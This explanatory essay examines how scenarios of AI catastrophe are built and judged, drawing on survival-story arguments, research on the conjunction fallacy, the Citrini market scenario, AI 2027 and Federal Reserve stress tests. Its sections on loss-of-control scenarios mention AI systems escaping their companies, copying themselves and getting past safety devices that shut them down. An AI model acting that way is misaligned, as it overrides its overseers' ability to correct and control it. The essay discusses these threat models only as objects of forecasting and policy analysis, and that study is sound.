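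If they are right, they have usefully refuted the idea that a catastrophic loss of control requires superintelligence. Their method also identifies the missing capability, so a reader knows what to watch for. Their recommendations follow from particular steps in the scenario. They want governments to keep such agents away from rogue groups, research ways to disable the agents, and make sure that essential services have backups that don't depend on computers.

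The evidence is weaker for the links between stages. Having six tools that can each do one stage doesn't show that a single system could do all of them in a row, unsupervised, while defenders try to stop it. The step from a successful attack to a catastrophe also rests on an argument about what governments will want to build and how easily software can copy itself, rather than on anything an AI system has done. Still, these doubts are specific enough to investigate.

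### The steps that gradual scenarios leave out

A scenario can also fail by omitting a step. Jedlička criticizes two scenarios from 2025 for this. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI systems gradually replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests.

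Jedlička notices that the feedback loops in both scenarios only make things worse. Historically, people have noticed what a technology was doing to them, argued about what it meant and organised against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for protection against AI. People also become attached to technologies, or resist them because they feel pressured. Early choices can fix a technology's path for decades, as the British parliament's choice of a railway gauge did in 1846. The United States, China and the European Union already regulate AI so differently that its effects are unlikely to be the same everywhere.

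Jedlička concludes that the scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, which is true of any detailed scenario. The scenarios also barely explain why the opposition loses, and this is a more serious weakness. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues do suggest that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

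The historical examples are inconclusive, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. To establish that its scenario is possible, "Gradual Disempowerment" only needs to show that resistance could fail. Showing that the scenario is likely would take reasons to think that resistance usually would fail, and in nearly every large country, because the paper predicts a permanent loss for the whole world.

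### Asking for a survival story

Critics usually ask people who fear an AI catastrophe to describe how it would happen, then look for flaws in the account. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead question people who expect humanity to survive. They start with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity, where destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that one of these two premises is false, so Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask which one and why.

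| Survival story | Premise it denies | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | AI will become extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and millions of systems at human level might be dangerous enough | Work on less dramatic risks |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | AI will become extremely powerful | Each developer gains by carrying on, while everyone shares the risk | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
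| Alignment: the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy us | Powerful AI will destroy humanity | AI systems and people may compete for resources and control | Research alignment and treat AI systems well |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Powerful AI will destroy humanity | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up | Build tools for detection and shutdown |

The table helps distinguish sceptical arguments that sound alike. *Why They Disagree* includes the argument that physical limits will stop AI from improving itself explosively. This is an incomplete technical plateau story, because it doesn't rule out danger from millions of systems that are no cleverer than people. The argument about gradual development with human guidance denies the other premise, and relies on alignment or oversight. Jedlička's protesters would bring about a cultural plateau if they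 won a lasting ban. Someone who dismisses AI takeover as science fiction without denying either premise hasn't yet given a reason to doubt it.

It also partly answers Dubber and Lazar. The two premises are very general, but the ways of denying them lead to different policies, some of which conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Someone counting on a ban has reason to plan how to use an accident or near miss when one comes, though Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

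Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics. A sceptic might reply that they need not tell a survival story until someone has shown that powerful AI would destroy us by default. That reply is fair, since a difficulty with each survival story is not evidence that all four will fail. But a sceptic who also gives catastrophe a very low probability does need some confidence in at least one of the stories.

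Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance that humanity is destroyed. This happens only if all four survival stories fail, so they multiply the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. At 10 percent each it is 66 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 0.01 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent if both plateaus fail, to keep the total at or below 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). People can use the method to find where they disagree, but the answers range too widely for it to establish who is right.

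The results also depend on the period considered, which for Cappelen and colleagues is a few thousand years. If oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, but the chance of avoiding it for ten years is 99 percent. A planner concerned with the 2030s can reasonably be much more optimistic about oversight than Cappelen and colleagues are, especially if ten safe years would give people time to solve alignment or agree on a ban.

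### A graded scale of possibility

Survival stories and disaster stories should meet the same standard. Since "possible" can mean so many things, it helps to say how much the evidence for a scenario shows.

| Grade | What the author has to show | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | The steps don't contradict one another | The story is worth checking against the facts |
| Consistent with what is known | No established fact about AI, people or physics rules out a step | Nobody can claim to know that it won't happen |
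| Supported step by step | Real systems or institutions have done each thing the story requires, or something close to it | "It can't happen" is hard to maintain, and defences against particular steps are worth considering |
| Likely | The steps would follow one another often enough, even when people resist | The scenario family can guide forecasts |

A scenario is epistemically possible if it is consistent with what is known. Demonstrating its steps gives evidence that it is objectively possible, but not proof, because the steps might not work together. Even if they do, the scenario is only as well supported as its weakest step. Dubber and Lazar (2025) say they had support for each step of their cyberattack scenario until the final stage, which was merely consistent with what they knew.

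A grade should also be dated, because AI capabilities and the evidence for them change. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, gives two requirements for the usual loss-of-control scenarios. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, and they must use them that way, whether by design or by accident. In June, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described the evidence for such capabilities as growing but the capabilities as still insufficient. That judgement kept the scenarios below the third grade in mid-2025, but it does not cover the systems of late 2026. Newer demonstrations of capability would meet only the first requirement, so researchers would still need to find out how often AI systems use these capabilities against their developers' wishes.

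No number of demonstrations is enough to show that a scenario is likely rather than just possible. A laboratory can show that an AI system is able to copy itself to another computer without showing that one ever will. Demonstrations are not always necessary either, since a steady trend can make a capability likely before any system has it.

People who use a scenario may not need equally strong evidence for every step. A water company deciding whether to keep manual controls needs good evidence that an AI-run cyberattack could disable its computers. It doesn't need to know whether the attacker would be a runaway military agent, a criminal gang or a foreign government, because manual controls would be useful against all of them.

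## Correcting for the pull of a vivid story

People usually judge how likely a scenario is after reading the story, and reading it changes their judgement. Adding a step cannot make a scenario more probable, but a step that supplies a cause or a motive often makes it feel more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy: judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

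### How added detail raises estimates

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but their average estimate was more than three times as high.

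The result was similar for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption. Forecasters put the probability at 0.22 percent for the fall alone and 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students in British Columbia estimated a 2.2 percent chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. When the question specified that an earthquake in California would cause the flood, the estimate was 3.1 percent.

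Details have this effect mainly when they seem to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a survey of men in British Columbia had picked a Mr. F. at random, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58 percent chose it. When the second answer instead said that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, only 29 percent chose it.

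Adding a motive has the same effect. Another group of students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked what a police investigation might conclude. Among those who saw the statement that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than the statement that he was a drug addict. Among those whose version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 percent did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise estimates when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader, which is the kind of detail a good scenario writer looks for.

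They suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first estimate then raises the second. Suppose a reader thinks an AI system has a 5 percent chance of escaping from its company and, if it escapes, a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of both is 3 percent, but a story that opens with the escape draws the reader's attention to the 60 percent.

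These experiments don't show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the questions to produce it. In Istanbul, each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who hadn't thought about Poland could reasonably decide, once reminded of it, that a diplomatic break was more likely than it had seemed. In that case the 0.14 percent estimate was too low, and the longer story partly corrected it. The mistake on the heart attack question is harder to excuse, since the students had both statements in front of them.

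### Imagining an outcome

A story can make an event seem more likely even when it gives no reasons to expect it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, but this made no further difference.

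Carroll's interpretation is that people judge an event more likely when they can easily bring it to mind. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed instead that people explain or imagine something by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they see the problem differently, look for different information and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will increase their confidence in it.

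Explaining why something might happen can make it seem more likely, and the effect can last. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes earlier work in which people read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as joining the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought it more likely. In another study, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

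Someone who expects a quick takeover can test that belief by writing the takeover out month by month, which may reveal a missing step. But the writer has to assume for hours or weeks that the takeover occurs, so a writer who finds no gap may come away more confident than the exercise justifies. The writer of a long scenario spends more time imagining the takeover than any reader does.

### When a story corrects a blind spot

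If stories only ever raised estimates too far, readers could simply mark every vivid scenario down. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained in *Support Theory* (1994) why that would be a mistake. They proposed that people judge the probability of A rather than B as

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. A broad description such as "natural causes" brings fewer cases to mind than a list of them, so replacing the description with the list usually raises s.

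In one of their studies, students put the chance that an American death was due to natural causes at 58 percent. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent, so listing specific causes brought the total closer to the true figure, which was above 90 percent. The students put the chance of an unnatural cause at 32 percent, but separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53 percent, even further from the true figure, which was below 10 percent.

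The two lists together add up to 126 percent. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports the same problem among experts on world politics. After working through detailed scenarios for the countries they studied, some experts gave the possible futures probabilities that summed to more than 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who usually made better forecasts, were more prone to this error than those who explained everything with one big idea, because they could imagine more futures and found something plausible in each.

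Imagining a failure can still be a good way to find its causes. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as having certainly happened than when they treated it as only possible. Companies use this finding in the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons. By Koehler's account, treating the failure as certain should also make the team too confident that it will happen. The team should keep the list of reasons but estimate the probability some other way.

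Tversky and Kahneman drew a similar line. They thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but highly misleading as the main tool for estimating it. One reason is that a scenario favours an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If an AI company's safety plan could fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure is

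1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

A story in which the plan works would be more convincing than a story about any one of these failures. A good story can therefore make people complacent as easily as it can alarm them. Readers can overrate the one takeover story they are reading while underrating the family of scenarios it belongs to.

### What AI stories do to their audience

Most of this evidence comes from wars, elections and illnesses. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on AI with 10,800 participants. They saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. However, headlines are much shorter than scenarios, and the experiments measured concern,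 which can rise without making forecasts more or less accurate.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) worry more about governments. They compare a text by MIRI with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They argue that such narratives make some futures look inevitable and so narrow the policies that governments consider. For example, people who fear extinction press for central control, while people who want acceleration reject regulation. The argument is plausible, but the analysis covers only the recommendations in three texts, not what officials did after reading them.

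### Warnings that make themselves false

If people act on a warning, the disaster may not happen, and the author then gets a poor score for plain accuracy because the warning was useful. Suppose a scenario describes an AI system that corrupts patients' records after hospitals install an update without testing it. The author gives this an 80 percent chance at a typical hospital, and a complacent rival gives it 10 percent. Every hospital reads the scenario, tests the update and fixes the fault. If we score both numbers as simple forecasts, the author's Brier penalty is 0.64 (0.8²) and the rival's is 0.01 (0.1²).

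The scoring has gone wrong because the author's claim was conditional. It concerned hospitals that install the update *without testing it*, and there were none, so neither number should get a score. Now suppose that ten hospitals ignored the warning and seven of them lost records. We can score both forecasters on those ten:

author: (7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22
rival: (7 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.57.

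The author now does much better, as seems right.

Conditional claims are hard to check. The ten hospitals that ignored the warning may have been careless in other ways too, in which case their losses would exaggerate the danger to an average hospital. People may also heed a warning only in part, leaving it unclear whether the condition held. Scenarios about the whole world are the hardest to check because there is no comparison group. If governments restrict AI development and no takeover follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions.

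Even when everyone heeds the warning, there may still be evidence of whether it was right. The hospitals that tested the update can report whether they found the fault. If they found nothing, the warning was probably wrong, which the absence of a disaster would not show on its own. Scenario writers could similarly name a fault that AI safety tests should find if the mechanism they describe is right. It also helps to publish two probabilities for the outcome, one if people carry on as they are and one if they take a stated precaution. A writer who publishes only one can later claim that it assumed whichever condition makes the forecast look better.

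### How a high-end climate pathway became "business as usual"

Readers can also treat a scenario as a forecast when its makers never intended it as one. Climate scientists built a pathway called RCP8.5 to study very high emissions. The number refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. The pathway lay near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy, and it assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold over the century. Many studies and news reports nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it described what would happen if people carried on as before.

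Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the pathway was useful for exploring unlikely, dangerous futures, but that presenting it as the likely result of inaction was misleading. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had matched it closely. That is a reason to use it for the next few decades, but much less reason to trust its assumptions about coal use in 2100.

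A study of RCP8.5 shows how bad things could get if emissions are extreme. The label "business as usual" led readers to take the results as what to expect, though the model's equations were the same under any name. Readers could easily make the same mistake with *AI 2027*. It presents its scenario as unusually fast, but a journalist or minister who hears about it second-hand may hear only the year in the title.

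### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38 percent. Citrini and Shah called it a scenario and, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), hoped it would leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe outcomes. The post that launched it had 19 million views in a day.

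The S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent on the Monday and American Express shares fell 7.2 percent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* links the scenario to falls in the shares of payment and delivery companies, including more than 8 percent for Capital One and more than 6 percent for DoorDash.

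The scenario was not the only cause. President Trump had threatened to raise global tariffs to 15 percent, tension with Iran was growing, and IBM's shares fell 13.1 percent after the AI company Anthropic released new coding tools. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that a self-published piece of fiction was part of the cause, which seems about right. Tariffs do not obviously explain why a credit card company's shares fell seven times as far as the index, but one day's prices cannot show how much of the fall the scenario caused. The market did not collapse either, since the index lost only 0.9 percent over the whole of February, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026).

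In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners although the programme occasionally reminded them that it was a drama. Historians have questioned how many people panicked. Still, both cases suggest that some people will miss a label saying "this is a scenario", or see it and react anyway.

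A frightening economic story could help cause a downturn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10 percent fall in share prices, if it lasted through the second quarter of 2026, would cut American economic growth by about half a percentage point. Scaled proportionally, a lasting 1 percent fall would cut growth by about 0.05 points, so that Monday's losses were far too small to matter much. But if a scenario had set off a lasting crash, the recession it predicted might have arrived without AI replacing any workers. Anyone scoring the scenario should then count the recession as a correct prediction of the outcome but give the mechanism no credit for it.

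Economists could criticise the mechanism before 2028. The trading firm Citadel Securities did so within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. It pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. It also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would require far more computing power, driving up its price, and that companies would keep human workers wherever computing cost more. It objected, too, that output creates income. Total spending could collapse while AI output grew only if workers lost nearly all their income and the owners of AI spent and invested almost none of theirs.

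The job postings are the weakest of these arguments, because they show only that the collapse hadn't started by early 2026. The point about income is much stronger, at least against a story in which spending collapses altogether, but it has less force against a milder version. In early industrial Britain, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period economists call "Engels' pause". Some think something similar has been happening in the United States and Britain since the 1970s. If AI continued that trend, many workers could be badly off even though total spending held up. Axios also pointed out that the story assumes no aggressive response from Washington to mass unemployment. Jedlička found the same kind of omission in stories of gradual decline.

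### Whether *AI 2027* encourages a race

Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* makes a related criticism, that *AI 2027* treats a dangerous contest between the United States and China as inevitable and could therefore undermine the cooperation needed to avoid one. The newsletter offers no evidence that this has happened, but it is easy to explain how it could.

In an example with invented payoffs, an American official is deciding whether to race or slow down and thinks China will race with probability q.

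| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| America slows down | 10 | 0 |
| America races | 7 | 2 |

Slowing down is worth 10(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 7(1 − q) + 2q, so slowing down is better only if q is below 0.6. An official who puts q at 0.5 would slow down, but would race if a convincing story about Chinese spies and secret data centres raised that estimate to 0.7. Chinese officials who see this may then reason the same way, in which case the story will have helped bring about what it described.

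Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He could easily have thought this without reading the paper, so the interview shows that the worry about a race is realistic, but not that the scenario caused it.

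The AI Futures Project says it wrote AI 2027 as a prediction, not a recommendation. The plot supports this, because nearly everyone dies in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, and the group has also urged companies to slow down. A reader who accepts that ending should change the table's bottom row as well as q, since winning a race is worth nothing if nobody can control the winning system.

This is a good answer for readers who believe in both the race and the misaligned AI. But some will find the race convincing and the misaligned AI far-fetched, and they will read the scenario as an argument for hurrying. A statement of intent can't prevent that, but the scenario could make it less likely by describing how the two countries might reach and check an agreement in as much detail as it describes how one steals from the other.

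### Ways to correct the estimate

As a first correction, a reader can estimate the probability of the whole family of scenarios, such as "AI systems escape human control by 2035," and write it down before reading the story. If the estimate is higher afterward, it helps to try to state in one sentence what the story added. A new consideration, such as "a system could influence its own next round of training," is a reason to change the estimate. If the escape has only become easier to picture, the first estimate was probably better.

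The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the combination. Two small changes helped:

| What the students estimated | Share who made the mistake |
| --- | --- |
| Percentages of men | 65% |
| The same, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
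| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The same wording works for scenarios. In the invented figures from earlier, a company trains a capable system with unintended goals in 50 out of 100 futures, and the system escapes in 30 of those 50. If there are 60 equally likely ways to escape, each one happens in only one future out of 200. Counting this way makes it easier to see that adding the spy, the stolen cryptocurrency and the year doesn't make the escape more likely. Futures are harder to count than men in a survey, though, so the improvement may be smaller.

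Another correction is to write a rival story with a different outcome. In three experiments by Hirt and Markman, people explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event. Those who explained two made less biased judgements afterwards, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, apparently because they went on to consider other outcomes as well. The effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative. A reader of *AI 2027* should therefore give the rival story the same care, with its own companies, months and causes, rather than a single line saying that progress might slow down. In one such story, AI systems write nearly all the code by 2027, but research barely speeds up because the companies don't have enough chips to run the experiments.

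Tetlock's experts show the risk of working through several stories without checking that the probabilities add up. If a reader gives four mutually exclusive stories probabilities of 30, 40, 35 and 30 percent, the total is 135 percent, which is impossible even before allowing for other futures. Dividing each number by 1.35 would bring the total to 100 percent, but it assumes that all four are inflated by the same proportion and that nothing else can happen. It is better to go back and ask which story gained most from being well written.

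Authors can help by stating how confident they are in each part of a scenario. Lifland gave a low probability to the *AI 2027* team's guess about the goals of the story's AI systems, but only in an interview a year after the story came out. Readers need that probability next to the passage about the goals, so they can see that the plot continues from one guess among several. Citrini's scenario could also have stated how likely it was that the government would barely respond, as it assumed. A bank using the scenario would then have known which assumption to change first.

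## What bank stress tests demand of a hypothetical scenario

Every year the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, describes a recession that nobody expects to happen and calculates how the country's large banks would get through it. The practice began during the financial crisis, when investors no longer trusted banks to know their own losses. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was at the Treasury during the crisis, recalls that in 2009 officials tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper than forecasters expected and required 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised the money from private investors within six months. Barr adds that the government's readiness to step in also played a big role.

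### The recession of 2026

In the "severely adverse" scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, investors suddenly become less willing to take risks at the start of 2026. Share prices fall by about 58 percent in three quarters, with two-thirds of the fall in the first. Households and companies cut their spending, and unemployment rises from 4.5 percent at the end of 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent. The Fed gives a quarterly path for each of 28 variables up to the beginning of 2029 and applies the scenario to 32 banks. It says repeatedly that the scenario is not a forecast.

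The Fed's scenario has no characters and hardly any plot. The Fed doesn't explain why investors become fearful, because a bank's credit card losses depend on how many customers lose their jobs, whatever started the trouble. The Fed has kept the difference-makers, the features that change a bank's losses, and left out nearly everything else.

### How the scenario becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its shareholders after it paid everyone it owes. Regulators divide the most dependable kind of capital by the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. If that ratio reaches zero, the bank has none of that capital left to absorb further losses.

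The Fed's models combine the scenario with detailed data from each bank to project its income, losses and capital over nine quarters. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that under the scenario the 32 banks would lose about $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent before recovering to 12.7 percent. Every bank would stay above the legal minimum of 4.5 percent.

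Banks go on earning money in a recession, which offsets the loss. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, they would take in $719 billion before losses over the nine quarters. Losses and the money set aside for bad loans would use up $718 billion of that, leaving a profit of about $1 billion before tax. Capital still dips because much of the loss comes before the income that covers it.

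Under rules that the Fed adopted in 2020, each bank's result determines how much extra capital it must hold:

buffer = the larger of 2.5 percent and (projected fall in the capital ratio + one year's planned dividends).

First Citizens' capital ratio, for example, falls from 11.2 percent to 6.7 percent, a drop of 4.5 points. Adding dividends of 0.2 points (an invented figure) would give a buffer of 4.7 percent, and adding the 4.5 percent minimum would bring the requirement to 9.2 percent. Charles Schwab's ratio starts at 30.4 percent and never falls below that in the recession, so it would need only the 2.5 percent buffer, or 7 percent in all. The very largest banks also have a surcharge. Everyone knows before the test begins that a bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on payouts to shareholders.

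The 2026 results did not have this effect, however, because the Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the old buffers did not reflect the banks' latest risks.

### Rules for writing the recession

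The Fed doesn't choose each number freely. It uses published guides, some of them in force since 2019 and others proposed in 2025.

| Variable | Guide | Result for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | Rises by 3 to 5 points, or to 10 percent if that is higher | From 4.5 to 10 percent |
| House prices relative to income | Fall by at least 25 percent, or to their low point in the Great Recession | House prices fall 30 percent |
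| Share prices | Fall by 50 percent, plus half of the past year's rise or minus half of the past year's fall, with a limit of 10 points either way | They had risen 16 percent, so they fall 58 |

These guides make the test harsher in good times. If unemployment starts at 4 percent, it has to rise by 6 points to reach 10, but if it starts at 8 percent, a rise of 3 to 5 points is enough. Without these guides, banks would need the least capital at the height of a boom, when borrowers look safest, and the most in a slump, when the economy needs banks to lend.

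The other variables in the scenario have to be consistent with unemployment, so once the Fed has set the path of unemployment, it uses a small model of the economy to work out several of them. One equation links unemployment to output, a second links it to inflation, and a third describes how a central bank usually sets interest rates in response. In the 2026 scenario, these equations give a 4.6 percent fall in output, inflation of about 1 percent and short-term interest rates close to zero. An author who chose each of these separately could easily end up with a deep recession in which prices soar for no reason.

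Alongside the recession scenario, the Fed publishes a baseline that follows the average of private forecasts, in which unemployment rises only to 4.6 percent and then gradually falls to 4.2. Readers can compare the two to see how far the recession departs from what economists expect, which is harder to do with most AI scenarios.

For the 2026 test, the Fed also published a draft of the scenario for comment and received five responses. One commenter had tried to reproduce several of the Fed's numbers from the published description of the model and could not. This kind of criticism is useful for any scenario, but few AI scenarios are specific enough to allow it.

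### Too severe or too mild

One commenter called the draft scenario "overly severe and implausible", according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). The commenter objected partly to individual numbers, such as a fall in share prices of more than 50 percent. Share prices fell by 46 percent in the recessions of 1973 and 2001 and by 48 percent in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The commenter also thought the variables would not move together as they did in the draft.

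The Board replied that no two recessions have been identical and that a test should prepare banks for things that have not happened before. It also argued that a larger fall made sense because share prices were high. It kept the severity of the main scenario but softened a few of the shocks for banks with large trading operations.

Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, makes the opposite complaint, that the same draft is "at the low end of stressfulness" compared with earlier tests. The results partly support this, since the banks' combined capital ratio fell by less than in other recent years. But the fall also depends on the banks, whose income had grown, and the 2026 test covered 32 banks, up from 22 in 2025. The scenario was harsher than the year before on share prices and commercial property but milder on output and house prices,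 so people could reasonably disagree about its overall severity.

A smaller dispute concerned the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. In the scenario it stays high for much longer than it has in past crises. A commenter suggested a curve that falls quickly at first and then levels off. The Board agreed that this might fit history well but kept a straight-line decline, partly because the economy in its scenario keeps getting worse for more than a year after the crash. The Board was choosing between matching the past and keeping the story consistent, and it at least explained its choice.

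### A mathematical definition of "severe but plausible"

Regulators have long asked for scenarios that are severe but plausible, and the dispute over the 2026 test shows how vague that phrase is. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) gave it an exact meaning in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. They define a region of plausible scenarios around the expected one, then search it for the scenario in which the bank loses most.

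Their measure of plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance. If x is a list of values for all the variables in a scenario, μ is the list of expected values, and Σ is a table of how much the variables vary and how they move together, the distance is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

With one variable, D(x) is the number of standard deviations between scenario x and the expected value, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a departure from that value. With several variables, it also accounts for which ones usually move together. The task is then to find the largest loss L(x) among all scenarios with D(x) at most some limit k.

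An invented bank with two risks shows how this works. Unemployment has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and house prices have one of 10 percent. The correlation between higher unemployment and lower house prices is 0.6. If unemployment is *a* standard deviations above its expected value and house prices are *b* standard deviations below theirs, then

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.6 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.6²).

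The bank loses $4.5 billion for each extra point of unemployment and $1 billion for each 1 percent off house prices.

| Unemployment, compared with expected | House prices, compared with expected | Distance | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points higher | 20% lower | 2.2 | $38 billion |
| 4 points higher | 20% higher | 4.5 | A gain of $2 billion |
| 4 points higher | As expected | 2.5 | $18 billion |
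| 4 points higher | 12% lower | 2.0 | $30 billion |
| 3.5 points higher | 18% lower | 2.0 | $34 billion |

The movements in the first two rows are equally large, but the second scenario is twice as far away because house prices rarely boom while people are losing their jobs. Someone who checked each number separately would miss this.

In the third row, the author has raised unemployment and left house prices unchanged, as if that were the neutral choice. In the fourth, house prices fall by the amount expected given the higher unemployment. This scenario is more plausible, and the bank loses $12 billion more in it. Breuer and colleagues show that when an author fixes only some of the variables, the scenario is most plausible if the rest are set to their expected values given those choices. The Fed uses a small model of the economy for a similar purpose.

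The last row is the worst scenario within a distance of 2. A typical surprise in unemployment costs this bank $9 billion and a typical surprise in house prices costs it $10 billion, so the standard deviation of its total loss is

√(9² + 10² + 2 × 0.6 × 9 × 10) = $17 billion,

and its worst loss within distance k is 17k, or $34 billion when k is 2. A bank that lost money only on unemployment would have a different worst scenario within the same distance, the one in the fourth row. So there is no single most dangerous recession, since the answer depends on what each bank owns.

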